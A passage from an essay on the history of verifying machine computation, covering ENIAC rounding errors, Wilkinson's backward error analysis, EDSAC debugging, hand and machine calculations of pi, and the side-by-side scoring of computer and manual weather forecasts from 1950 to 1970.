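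A total rounding error of 29 units in the last digit spoils the last two digits of the answer, while an error of 5,000 units spoils the last four. Each of ENIAC's accumulators held only ten digits, so its users had good reason to hope that rounding errors would cancel out. The mathematician Hans Rademacher had published formulas for the truncation and rounding errors of a step-by-step calculation, and his formula for typical rounding error assumed that the dropped digits were random.

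Huskey (1949), in *On the Precision of a Certain Procedure of Numerical Integration*, tested these formulas on ENIAC using the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x, which produce the sine and cosine. ENIAC solved them from 0.1 to 0.9 radians with about ten different step lengths, from 0.002 down to 0.000002. Huskey compared the results with printed tables prepared by human computers at the Mathematical Tables Project and used Rademacher's formula to remove the truncation error, leaving only the rounding error. With steps of 0.002, for instance, the cosine of 0.7 was wrong by 15 units in the tenth decimal place, compared with a typical error of 10 units predicted by the theory.

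With steps of 0.00002, the error in the sine jumped from +8 units at 0.5 radians to −190 at 0.6. By 0.9 it had reached −317, almost three times the typical error that the theory predicted. Huskey ran the calculation again and printed the results more often. The disturbance recurred, as it should on a machine that was working correctly, and the extra figures showed that most of it occurred between 0.5211 and 0.5264 radians, within about 260 steps.

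To advance the sine by one step, ENIAC added two amounts, each equal to 0.00001 times a value of the cosine. Huskey's figures for four neighbouring angles show what the rounding did to these amounts, here in units of the tenth decimal:

| Angle in radians | Exact amount | Amount after rounding | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52250 | 86,657.427 | 86,657 | 0.427 |
| 0.52252 | 86,656.429 | 86,656 | 0.429 |
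| 0.52254 | 86,655.431 | 86,655 | 0.431 |
| 0.52256 | 86,654.433 | 86,654 | 0.433 |

ENIAC rounded down every time. The amount fell by almost exactly one unit per step, so the dropped fraction hardly changed between steps. The sine lost nearly 0.9 of a unit at each step. Over the whole stretch, the fraction rose slowly to almost a half and then fell back, which is enough to account for a loss of about 200 units.

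Huskey also had ENIAC do the calculation with the two cosines added together before the multiplication. This makes no difference in algebra, but in the first row of the table the combined amount is 173,313.856, which rounds up to 173,314, an error of only 0.14. In this version the error grew only from 30 to 50 units between 0.5 and 0.6 radians. A laboratory without a table of sines could therefore have found the problem by running both versions, which disagreed by 240 units.

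Huskey advised relying on the maximum possible error instead of the typical one. That is safe but can greatly overstate the error. For this run the maximum is tens of thousands of units, while the actual error was 317. In an appendix, the physicist Douglas Hartree gave a way to recognise the dangerous cases. If a calculation keeps k decimals and takes steps of length h, the same digit can be dropped for roughly N steps in a row, where N = 1/(10ᵏ⁺¹ h³ |y″|) and y″ is the second derivative of the quantity being added up. Hartree thought the effect serious once N exceeded 3 or 4. For Huskey's run the formula gives about 1,400, several times the length of the actual disturbance, so it is more useful for identifying runs at risk than for estimating how long the disturbance will last.

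N is inversely proportional to the cube of the step length, so halving the steps makes it eight times larger. Halving the steps was also the standard way to detect truncation error, so a careful user could remove that error while making the rounding error worse. Hartree's remedy was to carry an extra digit through the part of the calculation where rounding error was a danger.

### From checking answers to proving bounds

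Rounding errors were a more serious worry when solving many linear equations at once. The usual method, elimination, subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove the unknowns one at a time, and the rounding errors of each stage enter the next. In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling estimated that the error could grow fourfold with every additional unknown. For 100 equations, it could grow by a factor of 4⁹⁹, or about 10⁶⁰, so a user would have to carry about sixty extra digits. If such growth had been typical, elimination would have been useless for the large problems that seemed to justify building electronic computers.

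Hotelling's figure was for the worst case, in which errors reinforced one another at every stage. In 1947 von Neumann and Goldstine proved a much lower limit for the symmetric equations that arise in fitting data by least squares. Their limit grew with the square of the number of equations, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the problem was to small changes. For 100 equations the square is 10,000, which means a loss of about four digits, plus any lost to the problem's sensitivity. Alan Turing, then at the National Physical Laboratory near London, studied several methods the same year. His paper *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* reported that the errors were normally moderate and that "no exponential build-up need occur".

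A hand calculation supported the same conclusion. James Wilkinson, who joined the laboratory in 1946, later recalled solving eighteen equations on desk calculators with Turing and two other colleagues. Turing expected the attempt to fail. When they put their answer back into the equations, it fitted about as well as the exact solution rounded to ten figures would have. Yet further work showed that the answer was correct to only about six figures.

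Wilkinson's explanation became known as backward error analysis, and he set it out in books published in 1963 and 1965. A small example shows the idea. Suppose that a machine keeps three digits and has to solve

3x + 4y = 7
2x + 2.69y = 4.68

The machine multiplies the first equation by two-thirds, which it stores as 0.667. After rounding, this gives 2.67y and 4.67. Subtracting this from the second equation leaves 0.02y = 0.01, so y is 0.5 and x is 1.67. The correct values are y = 0.571 and x = 1.57, so the machine's y is more than 12 per cent too low.

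Wilkinson asked which equations the computed answer would solve exactly. Putting x = 1.67 and y = 0.5 into the left-hand sides gives 7.01 and 4.685, where the original equations have 7 and 4.68. So the machine had solved exactly a problem that differed from the original by less than 0.2 per cent. Its arithmetic was about as good as three digits allow, and the error in y was large because these equations magnify small changes nearly ninety times. If 7 and 4.68 were measurements good to one part in 500, the computed answer would be as consistent with them as the correct one.

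Substituting the answer back into the equations is an obvious check, but here someone who did so would find discrepancies of 0.01 and 0.005 and might well accept a value of y that was 12 per cent wrong. The same was true of the eighteen equations. Substitution tests how well the machine has done the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much the problem magnifies the remaining errors.

Wilkinson's guarantee for elimination depended on the intermediate numbers not growing too large. He could construct equations in which they doubled at every stage, even if the program divided by the largest available number each time, as good programs did. Such cases almost never came up in practice, and a program could check for the growth while it ran. If the growth stayed small, a proof could cover a whole class of problems, including ones too large to work out by hand. The proof applied only if the program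 carried out the method correctly.

### Twenty mistakes in 126 lines

In 1948 *Automatic Computing Machinery*, a journal section edited by staff of the US National Bureau of Standards, listed four kinds of error in digital computing, explicitly excluding human errors: inaccurate data, rounding, truncation and machine malfunction. The discussion that followed dealt only with malfunctions, and recommended building checks into the equipment because a test problem might not reproduce all the conditions of the real one. Such checks would not detect mistakes in the program.

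The next year, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Wilkes discovered how large the omission was. His laboratory's computer, EDSAC, which held its program in the same memory as its numbers, first ran on 6 May 1949. Within weeks Wilkes was writing a program for Airy's equation, y″ = xy, which arises in the theory of the rainbow. An uncorrected paper tape of the program survived. *The Airy Tape* (Campbell-Kelly, 1990) studies the tape and describes the program as probably the first real application written for a stored-program computer.

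Wilkes's 126-line program contained 20 mistakes, according to *Paradigms Past* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1999). Some were typing errors, such as a V for a U. Wilkes had also left some instructions unfinished, put others in the wrong order and omitted some. He later recalled realising, on a walk between EDSAC and the tape punch, that he would spend much of his life "finding errors in my own programs."

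The magazine also says that EDSAC's first three programs had worked perfectly, in which case the Airy program would have come as a sudden shock. *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008) corrects this using the machine's log. The entry for 7 May, EDSAC's second day, reads "Table of primes attempted — programme incorrect", and a correct version first ran two days later.

A mistake such as a missing instruction usually produces obvious nonsense or no output, but one of Wilkes's mistakes was subtler. According to Cox, the program used a single-length number where it needed a double-length one, and nobody identified the mistake for 41 years. Such errors can leave figures that look reasonable, vary smoothly and come out the same in every run, so neither differencing nor repetition would detect them. Comparing the output with a table of known values does. J. C. P. Miller had published such a table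 for the Airy function in 1946. The function is 0.13529242 at x = 1, so a programmer whose output began 0.1353 but was wrong in later digits could see how many digits were correct. Once its output matched the table, the program could also be used for values or equations that nobody had tabulated, though with less certainty.

Wilkes gave the problem of reducing mistakes to his research student David Wheeler. *In Praise of 'Wilkes, Wheeler, and Gill'*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Wheeler devised a practical way to build programs from a library of subroutines, ready-made pieces of code for common operations such as taking a square root. The Cambridge library eventually held more than a hundred subroutines. Programmers who used them had less new code to write and so fewer chances to make mistakes, but a mistake in a library subroutine would be shared by every program that used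 it.

At first, programmers looked for mistakes by sitting at EDSAC and stepping through the program one instruction at a time, which tied up the machine. Wheeler wrote a "post-mortem" routine that printed part of the memory after a failure so that the programmer could study it elsewhere. Another student, Stanley Gill, wrote a routine that carried out a program as EDSAC would and printed a record of what the program was doing. Both routines relied on the fact that a mistake in a program does the same thing every time, so a programmer could trace it to its source even though repeating the run wouldn't reveal it. They were useful only once the programmer suspected that the answer was wrong.

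The work remained slow. In Hartley's *EDSAC 1 and after*, D. H. Shinn, who studied radio waves, remembers starting a program in December 1949 and getting the first solid results in February 1950. The EDSAC group's 1951 textbook warned that a program rarely worked the first time.

### People and machines correct each other

The printed table was right when it disagreed with ENIAC's sines, but ENIAC also exposed errors in printed tables. De Mol (2019), in *'A pretence of what is not'*, says that ENIAC ran more than a hundred different problems, including tables for number theory. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 1946, the number theorist Derrick H. Lehmer used it to find, for a long list of prime numbers, the lowest power of 2 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the prime. For 7, that is the third power, 2³, or 8. The results exposed errors in tables that Maurice Kraitchik had published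 before the war. Readers could easily check such corrections without having to trust ENIAC. If a table gave the sixth power for 7, a reader could confirm that 2⁶, or 64, leaves a remainder of 1, but that 8 does too.

William Shanks, an English amateur, had calculated 707 decimals of π by 1873, using the formula π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239). An independent calculation had confirmed the first 500 in 1854, but apparently nobody checked the later ones until 1945. Wittenberg University's *The Eniac and Pi* (2013) recounts that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had seen a hint of an error, because the digit 7 appeared too seldom in an earlier, 607-digit version of Shanks's result.

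D. F. Ferguson recalculated π from a different formula, π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985), and found that Shanks's digits were wrong after the 527th. *A New Approximation to π* (Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, 1947) traces the error to a zero that Shanks dropped in one term of the series. The omission changed 0080482897 to 0084828973 and moved every later digit of the term one place to the left.

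Ferguson checked his own work for slips. After each division he multiplied back and compared the result with an earlier line, and after copying a number he checked the copy. He also added arctan(1/20) and arctan(1/1985), which should sum to arctan(5/99), and compared the total with a separately computed value of arctan(5/99). The two values agreed to 710 places.

Meanwhile, John Wrench and Levi Smith had reused Shanks's formula to calculate π to 808 decimal places. Wrench checked parts of the work by remainders and did other parts twice on a desk machine. The result agreed with Ferguson's, which then ran to 710 places. When Ferguson extended his calculation to 812 places, he found errors in Wrench's later digits, and Wrench found another. In the conclusion of *A New Approximation to π*, Ferguson and Wrench (1948) corrected twelve digits, all beyond the 720th. Wrench's checks had missed these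 errors, and comparing the first 710 digits with Ferguson's did not reveal them.

The corrected digits of π later served as a check on ENIAC. In June 1949 von Neumann suggested computing π and e to many places to see whether their digits behaved like random ones, which interested people who needed random numbers for Monte Carlo work. *An ENIAC determination of π and e* (Reitwiesner, 1950) reports the results. The π calculation took 70 hours over the Labor Day weekend and gave 2,037 decimals. ENIAC could store only 200 digits in its accumulators, so it punched intermediate results on cards and read them back in. The calculation used the same formula as Shanks, and its first 808 decimals agreed with the hand-computed value.

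That was good evidence that the program was correct, because the same instructions produced the later digits. It was weaker evidence that the machine had worked properly throughout. A tube that failed while ENIAC was working on the 1,500th decimal of some term would not have affected the first 808 digits, much as Shanks's missing zero had not affected his first 527. Wrench and Smith had by then passed 1,000 decimals without an electronic computer, according to MAA (2009), but nobody had hand-computed digits to check roughly the second half of ENIAC's result. In 1954 another computer, IBM's NORC, produced 3,089 decimals in 13 minutes, enough to cover all of ENIAC's. NORC ran a different program but used the same formula.

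By 1961, when Wrench and the mathematician Daniel Shanks computed 100,000 decimals on an IBM 7090, human computers had supplied only about one per cent of that number. Shanks and Wrench, in *Calculation of π to 100,000 Decimals*, therefore needed a check that the machine could do. They used two formulas:

π = 24 arctan(1/8) + 8 arctan(1/57) + 4 arctan(1/239)
π = 48 arctan(1/18) + 32 arctan(1/57) − 20 arctan(1/239)

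The two formulas have two of their three arctangents in common, which saved a good deal of machine time. An error e in arctan(1/57), one of the shared terms, would still make the two results disagree, because it would change the first value of π by 8e and the second by 32e.

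## Weather services run computer and manual forecasts side by side, 1950–1970

Weather services could compare a forecast with the weather a day or two after issuing it, so they had less need of a second calculation than Daniel Shanks and John Wrench, who needed a second formula because nobody could look up the 100,000th decimal of π. Checking a forecast by hand would also have taken too long. During the First World War the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated how the pressure at a single point would change over six hours. The work took six weeks, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, and the answer was completely unrealistic. Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 human computers to keep pace with the weather around the globe.

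Forecasters were already drawing maps of the next day's weather by hand, so a weather service could run a computer alongside them, score both sets of maps against the observed weather, and build up a record over months. Like any comparison with observation, this check can reveal an error without identifying its cause. It also comes too late to stop a bad forecast from going out, but a service can repeat it every day.

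### Four forecasts on ENIAC

The first computer forecasts were for weather that had already happened. In March 1950 five meteorologists came to Aberdeen to use ENIAC for a project that von Neumann had started at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts that they worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions. They produced four 24-hour forecasts, starting from maps of 5, 30 and 31 January and 13 February 1949.

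Their model was barotropic, meaning that it treated the atmosphere as a single layer. It worked from a map of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. That height is around 5.5 kilometres, lower in regions called troughs and higher in ridges. The wind blows roughly along the contour lines and is faster where they lie close together. The map therefore gives the wind, and the wind gives the vorticity, a measure of how fast the air at each point is turning.

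The model had one rule, D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0. Here ζ is the air's vorticity relative to the ground, f is the vorticity it has because the Earth is turning, and D/Dt is the rate of change following the air, so the sum of ζ and f stays the same as the air moves. In units of 0.00001 per second, f is 7.3 at latitude 30° north and 10.3 at 45°. Air that leaves 30° turning anticlockwise with a ζ of 2 has a total of 9.3, so at 45° its ζ must be −1. This clockwise turning bends its path back towards the south. The rule could make troughs and ridges move and change shape, but it could not make a new storm grow out of the contrast between warm and cold air, because the model had no temperatures.

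For each time step, ENIAC calculated the vorticity at each grid point, how the wind would carry it, and the matching change in height. It then repeated the calculation from the new map. The team started with one-hour steps and lengthened them to two hours and then three when the longer steps gave practically the same forecasts, which showed that the truncation error in time was small. They couldn't test the grid spacing of 736 kilometres in the same way because ENIAC had no room for more points.

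Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, got an idea of the error from the grid by comparing one pair of maps. Both maps showed the weather of 31 January, which was used to check one forecast and to start the next, on grids with points in different places. Around a low off Portugal, one grid gave vorticities above 7 in the paper's units, while the other gave none higher than 4.

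They judged the forecasts by eye. The forecast from 5 January, dominated by an intense storm over the United States, was "uniformly poor". The next one had several good features, and the one from 31 January was better still. The last was hard to judge because much of the change took place over the Atlantic, where there were almost no observations. They also counted how many troughs and ridges moved at about the right speed in the forecasts. Of 20 troughs, 16 moved too slowly and four at about the right speed. Of 10 ridges, five were too slow, three too fast and two about right.

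Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so ENIAC could barely keep up with the weather. Much of that time went on handling punched cards, and the four forecasts together produced about 100,000 of them. Von Neumann estimated that the same calculations would have taken a human computer five years.

### Scoring a map

A judgement by eye is hard to repeat, and it needs a standard of comparison. The usual standard is persistence, the forecast that tomorrow's map will be the same as today's. Richardson compared the ENIAC forecasts with persistence by asking his wife Dorothy, for each case, whether the computed map or the unchanged one was closer to what happened. She thought the computed maps were better on average, but only slightly.

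In 1954 Sidney Teweles and Hermann Wobus published a numerical measure, the S1 score, which tests the differences in pressure or height between neighbouring places. These matter more to a forecaster than the heights themselves because they determine the wind. The score is

S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the differences) ÷ (sum of the larger differences)

where "larger" means whichever is greater for each pair of places, the forecast difference or the observed one, ignoring signs. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, explains the scale: a map that scores 20 is virtually perfect and one that scores 70 is worthless.

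Here is an example with four places in a row and heights in metres.

| | A | B | C | D | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 5,400 | 5,460 | 5,560 | 5,620 | 60, 100, 60 |
| Computer forecast | 5,450 | 5,490 | 5,570 | 5,670 | 40, 80, 100 |
| Persistence | 5,370 | 5,490 | 5,510 | 5,590 | 120, 20, 80 |

The computer's differences are wrong by 20, 20 and 40, a total of 80. Taking the larger of the forecast and observed difference each time gives 60, 100 and 100, a total of 260. S1 is the first total as a percentage of the second, which is 31. Persistence is wrong by 60, 80 and 20, and its larger differences are 120, 100 and 80, so its S1 is 53. The computer forecast the pattern of the wind much better, but its typical (root-mean-square, or RMS) error in the heights is 39 metres, against 36 for persistence, because all its heights are too high.

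Charney and colleagues had published no scores for their real forecasts, so Lynch rewrote their program from the published description and ran it on a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather. The new maps looked much like the originals, and they also showed the storm on 5 January moving too slowly. This suggests that the ENIAC program carried out the method correctly.

| Forecast from | Mean error: computer / persistence | RMS error: computer / persistence | S1: computer / persistence |
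|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 56 / −9 m | 113 / 95 m | 61 / 62 |
| 30 January | 31 / 6 m | 99 / 115 m | 46 / 63 |
| 31 January | −35 / 20 m | 93 / 89 m | 46 / 58 |
| 13 February | 39 / 1 m | 82 / 81 m | 39 / 50 |

Persistence has the lower RMS error in three of the four cases, but the computer forecast has a clearly better S1 score in three and is nearly tied in the first. Most of this disagreement comes from the mean error. Without it, the RMS errors of the computer forecasts fall to 98, 94, 86 and 72 metres, against 95, 115, 87 and 81 for persistence, and only the forecast from 5 January is clearly no better than assuming no change.

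S1 penalizes a forecast less for overstating a difference between two places than for understating it by the same amount. If the true difference is 100 metres, a forecast of 150 scores 33 and a forecast of 50 scores 50. The same error in metres also produces a lower score when the real differences are large, so comparing two forecasting methods requires scores from the same days.

A forecast's score also depends on the accuracy of the map used to check it. The Weather Bureau's map for 6 January 1949 showed a low over the Gulf of California that the ENIAC forecast lacked. Lynch found that the modern reconstruction also lacks this low, so the error may have been in the map rather than the forecast.

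### The Joint Unit's first year

*IBM 701 and Operational NWP*, an online history that draws on work by Charles Yang and Anders Persson, describes how the American weather services adopted numerical forecasting. In late 1952 a committee of the services' leaders, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked a subcommittee to study the method. In 1953 the subcommittee recommended a joint unit, but warned that progress would be slow and that traditional forecasting would have to continue alongside the new work. The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit at Suitland, Maryland, on 1 July 1954, with the meteorologist George Cressman as director. After trials of two computers that calculated at similar speeds, the services chose the IBM 701 because it read and printed data faster.

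The Unit began daily forecasts on 6 May 1955. Philip Thompson, one of its meteorologists, reported on the first year at a conference whose papers appeared in Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Symposium über Numerische Wettervorhersage in Frankfurt a. M* (1957). By then the Unit was running three models: a three-level model from Charney's group, the barotropic model, and Thompson's two-level model, called thermotropic. The times below are in Greenwich time.

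| Model | Forecasts for | Observations from | Forecast ready | Time already gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level | 24 and 36 hours | 15:00 | About 23:30 | 8½ hours |
| Barotropic | 24, 48 and 72 hours | 03:00 | About 17:30 | 14½ hours |
| Thermotropic | 36 hours | 03:00 | About 12:00 | 9 hours |

The Unit compared its maps with those of the National Weather Analysis Center, whose forecasters prepared the country's short-range forecasts by judgement and experience. It scored the maps with S1, already the Center's official measure. Over five months, the barotropic maps for 500 millibars scored slightly but not significantly better than the three-level ones, and both were about as good as the Center's. Nearer the ground, at 1,000 millibars, the three-level maps looked slightly worse than the Center's. In April 1956 the Unit started issuing thermotropic forecasts, which were consistently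 better at 500 millibars and comparable at 1,000. Thompson put the limit of useful forecasts at about three days and concluded that the computer had essentially matched 20 years of a senior forecaster's experience.

Later official histories are much harsher. NCEP's *Our History*, published by the Unit's present-day successor, calls the 1955 results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters" and says that the Unit had no operational model until 1958. NOAA says that the early forecasts could not compete with manual ones. Thompson was reporting on his own unit's work, and the thermotropic model had been running for less than two months. But he wrote at the time and gave scores, while the later histories give none for 1955.

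Both accounts could be largely true. A 24-hour barotropic forecast that was ready 14½ hours after the observations covered only the next 9½ hours, however well it scored. A five-month average can also hide days when the forecast was poor, and a forecaster who cannot tell in advance which days those will be has reason to ignore the map every day. The maps also did not directly show rain, cloud or fog.

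The machine can't have helped, since the online history says that an IBM 701 ran for about 30 minutes between failures. If failures came at random, only about one in twenty 90-minute runs would have finished without a failure. But the Unit had completed more than 500 routine forecasts by May 1956, so probably either its own machine was more reliable than that or the operators could resume interrupted runs.

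### Errors that came back every day

With hundreds of forecasts, the Unit's staff could inspect each failure and look for errors that recurred. Four forecasts would have been too few to tell whether an error was due to chance or was a systematic error in the model. Thompson listed the most serious errors.

| Recurring error | Probable cause | Test or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False highs, mainly in the lowest layers | Standard values in place of the air's true rotation and stability | Forecasts with and without this simplification |
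| False highs at all levels, mostly along warm ridges | The rule for getting the wind from the heights | Forecasts from two kinds of starting wind |
| Errors spreading inwards, over an area half the size of the US in 36 hours | Wrong values at the edges of the grid | A larger grid |
| Too little storm development east of the Rocky Mountains | A model with no mountains | Adding large-scale terrain |
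| Medium-sized features too slow, small ripples growing | Truncation error from the grid | More accurate formulas and occasional smoothing |

The ENIAC forecasts also had the slow movement shown in the last row. Truncation error can cause it, because a grid underestimates how steeply the vorticity changes from place to place. For a wave eight grid intervals long, the standard formula gives 90 per cent of the true slope, and for one four intervals long, 64 per cent. The model moves these waves too slowly by the same proportion, even with the right wind. Charney and colleagues had thought that truncation error was not responsible, because their formula did not systematically underestimate the wind. The Unit's experiments showed that better formulas reduced the error.

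The false highs along warm ridges came from the way the early models calculated wind. They used the geostrophic rule, in which wind speed is the slope of the pressure surface multiplied by g/f, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the Coriolis parameter. Since f is smaller nearer the equator, the same slope gives a stronger wind there. Air flowing north between two evenly spaced contours would slow from 14 metres per second at 30° to 10 at 45°, so more air would enter the region than leave it. The barotropic equation assumes that air never accumulates this way. Combining it with geostrophic winds produced false changes in vorticity, and the forecasts showed high pressure building without a physical cause.

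The Unit tested this by starting some barotropic forecasts from geostrophic winds and others from winds calculated with the balance equation, which avoids the piling up. Thompson concluded that the geostrophic rule was at fault. In 1957 Frederick Shuman, another meteorologist in the Unit, explained the inconsistency in the equations and published a practical way to solve the balance equation on a computer.

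Lynch's re-creation supports the diagnosis. He reran the four ENIAC forecasts with an equation that avoids the worst of the problem. The average heights were 5 to 19 metres lower, and the RMS errors fell by 5 to 10 metres. Charney and colleagues may have seen the fault in 1950. They noticed that almost every minimum of vorticity, the kind that goes with high pressure, grew stronger during the computation, although under the model's rule it should have stayed the same. The maxima did not have this problem. They attributed the strengthening to the coarse grid.

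The second error appeared when the Unit enlarged its grid to keep the edges away from the area of interest. The new grid covered most of the Northern Hemisphere, so it was large enough to include waves with only two or three crests around the globe. Such waves hardly move in the real atmosphere, but in the forecasts they moved rapidly west.

The model's own rule produces this drift. In the simplest case, a wave of length L in a west wind of speed U travels east at

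c = U − βL²/4π²

where β is the rate at which f increases towards the north. At 45° and with a wind of 20 metres per second, a storm-sized wave 4,700 kilometres long moves east at 11 metres per second, which is reasonable. For a wave three times as long, the second term is nine times larger. That wave moves west at about 61 metres per second, or 5,300 kilometres a day.

Paul Wolff, a US Navy meteorologist at the Unit, showed in 1958 how much these waves were damaging the forecasts, and removed the error by holding the longest waves in place while the model forecast the rest. This worked but did not address the physical cause, which Cressman found the same year. In a very long wave, air does pile up and spread out a little, and the resulting change in its rotation counteracts the drift. Cressman added a term to the model for this effect. In the simple case, it divides the speed by 1 + (L/L₀)²,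 where L₀ is a constant length. If L₀ is 9,000 kilometres, the long wave's backward speed drops from 61 to 18 metres per second, while the storm-sized wave slows only from 11 to 9.

The two corrections worked in opposite directions. The false highs appeared because the starting winds let air pile up when the model assumed it could not, and the long waves moved backwards because the model did not let air pile up. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed either error, because the arithmetic was correct in both cases.

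Cressman also automated some of the work done by hand at the start of a forecast. Charney and colleagues had taken their starting heights from maps drawn by analysts, who cared more about smooth contours than about their exact spacing. They later decided that an automatic method would have been better. In Cressman's method, the computer starts with a first guess at each grid point and corrects it using the observations within a distance R. An observation at distance d gets a weight of (R² − d²)/(R² + d²), so if R is 600 kilometres, a balloon sounding 300 kilometres away gets a weight of 0.6 and one 600 kilometres away gets a weight of zero.

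In 1958 the Unit put these improvements into a single-layer model on a new IBM 704 computer. The models of 1955 and 1956 included more physics, but Shuman calls the 1958 model the first skilful one to become operational. Because it had only one layer, it needed little enough computation to run over a hemisphere, and its faults were easier to trace.

### From two sets of maps to one

In January 1958 the civilian part of the Unit and the National Weather Analysis Center merged into the National Meteorological Center, which brought together the people who drew maps by hand and those who ran the computer. By 1960 computer forecasts of the upper air were starting to beat manual ones, though forecasters could still predict surface conditions better.

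*The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record* (Hirano, 1992) dates the scores back to 1947, so the services had a record from before computers. Shuman converts S1 into a percentage of skill, 2 × (70 − S1), for 36-hour forecasts at 500 millibars over North America. Skill rose gradually from about 30 per cent at the start of computer forecasting to about 60 per cent in the mid-1970s, which corresponds to S1 falling from about 55 to 40. If Thompson was right that the computer's forecasts and the Center's manual ones were equally good in 1955–56, the manual maps of that time also scored near 55.

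The Center scored its forecasts of heavy rain by dividing the area where it had correctly predicted rain by the total area where rain was predicted or observed. If forecasters predict rain in 100 squares on a map, rain falls on 100, and 40 are in both groups, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. In September 1960 the Center formed a group of meteorologists to turn numerical forecasts into forecasts of rainfall amounts, and the score rose sharply. It then improved little for fifteen years, while forecasts of winds and pressure kept getting better. The sharp rise came from people learning to use the computer's maps, and presumably they were soon using most of the helpful information in them.

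By 1977 the Center's forecasts were 85 per cent automated. The Center was also choosing new models by running them in parallel with the existing computer model, which had replaced the human forecaster as the standard of comparison. It planned to test three possible replacements for the hemispheric model on selected cases, then run the best one alongside the current model until the staff were satisfied that it had more skill.

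### Sweden starts early and Britain waits

Sweden was issuing numerical forecasts before the United States was. The Swedish meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby first approached the civilian weather service, which thought an experiment in numerical forecasting belonged in a university. He then went to the Air Force's weather service, whose commander, Oskar Herrlin, believed that ordinary forecasting had stopped improving. The experiment's cost was also small compared with the rest of the military budget.

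The trial came in September 1954, when 45,000 soldiers were on manoeuvres in central Sweden. The exercise included a simulated nuclear attack, and the direction of the fallout would depend on winds high above the ground. According to the online history, barotropic forecasts from the Swedish computer BESK were far more successful than the subjective ones. One exercise is a small sample, but it tested the model on high-level winds, which it forecast best and which its users needed to know. From December, the Air Force's weather service made numerical forecasts for the North Atlantic region three times a week.

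*Numerical Forecasting with the Barotropic Model*, which Bolin submitted in January 1955, reports results from Stockholm. His most successful 72-hour forecast had a correlation of 0.87 with the observed changes in height and a relative error of 0.58. If relative error is the size of the mistakes divided by the size of the changes, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would score 1. Bolin also found that errors from the edges of the map had little effect at its centre after 24 hours but could matter after 72.

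The Swedes wrote a guide for the forecasters who received the computer's maps. It advised them to generally accept the numerical forecast and listed the situations in which that forecast was known to go wrong. The forecasters still had to explain to the public why a forecast could change drastically from one day to the next.

Britain had started experimenting at about the same time. The Met Office's *Numerical Weather Prediction at 60* (2025) traces its work to the early 1950s, when Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds made the first trials under John Sawyer. They had to borrow computer time, first at Manchester University and then from Lyons, a catering company. The Met Office did not have its own machine until 1959.

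Reginald Sutcliffe, who directed the research, preferred models with several layers because storms over Britain depend on contrasts between warm and cold air, which a single-layer barotropic model leaves out. The physics was sound, but with the extra layers a small computer could cover only a small area, so errors from the edges reached the middle sooner. The Americans had gone back to one layer after meeting the same problem, but the British kept their models in trials for more than a decade.

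The Met Office's new director, John Mason, set the start of operational computer forecasts for 2 November 1965, although staff protested that they needed another six to twelve months. He invited the press, and the first day's forecast was accurate. It was reportedly "the best forecast for the next several months", so the staff's doubts were probably justified and the first day's success was little evidence that the forecasts were reliable. Mason doesn't seem to have based the date on any published score. In Sweden, Herrlin had decided to start after a test against manual forecasts, while in America a committee had ordered daily forecasts before anyone knew how good they would be.

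British forecasters still had a lot of work to do after 1965. According to *The history of UK weather forecasting* (Young and Grahame, 2023), the early models gave guidance on how weather systems might behave two or three days ahead, but forecasters had to infer where the rain and cloud would be. Satellite pictures later helped them do this.

### Snellman's warning

Some meteorologists had worried from the beginning about how computers would affect their work. Sutcliffe wrote in 1956 that if machines ever calculated the weather with monotonous success, "one satisfying profession will be lost to man". Twenty years later Leonard Snellman, who had been chief of scientific services in the US Weather Bureau's Western Region, raised a different concern, about the forecasts themselves.

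In 1968 Snellman sent everyone in the region a term paper by Murphy, an Air Force captain, titled *Numerical Weather Prediction and Synoptic Meteorology*. The paper called numerical forecasting one of the most significant advances in meteorology. But in 1977 Snellman warned that forecasters were passing on the computer's output instead of practising meteorology, a trend he called "meteorological cancer". Forecasters who stopped studying the observations would lose the ability to recognise when the computer was wrong.

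An article Shuman wrote the same year suggests an answer to Snellman, though it was not written as a reply. It describes computer forecasts as guidance for local forecasters and lists the work left to people: warning of tornadoes and floods, advising farmers and fire crews, and helping communities prepare for disasters. On this view, a forecaster who accepts a good map from the computer has more time for work the computer cannot do. Snellman's point still applies to that work, because someone issuing a flood warning has to know whether the map it is based on can be trusted.

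According to NOAA, human interpretation has improved the computer's forecasts by a consistent amount throughout their history. If so, forecasters as a group did more than pass on the computer's output. But most of the average improvement could have come from small local corrections on ordinary days, whereas Snellman feared large errors on rare days. To test for these, a service would have to score those days separately and check how often its forecasters had departed from the computer's map and whether they had been right to do so.

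## NASA and the hand check of John Glenn's orbit, 1953–1962

A weather service could compare hundreds of forecasts with the actual weather while deciding how far to trust its computer. NASA had only a few uncrewed flights to test its computers before John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, on 20 February 1962. According to a well-known story, Glenn was not ready to fly until Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at the agency's Langley laboratory in Virginia, checked the computer's figures by hand.

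The story rests mostly on what Johnson remembered about fifty years later. An earlier case is better documented. In a technical note that Johnson published in 1960 with the engineer Ted Skopinski, a computer was used to check a method simple enough for a person to carry out with a desk calculator.

### Human computers and machines at Langley

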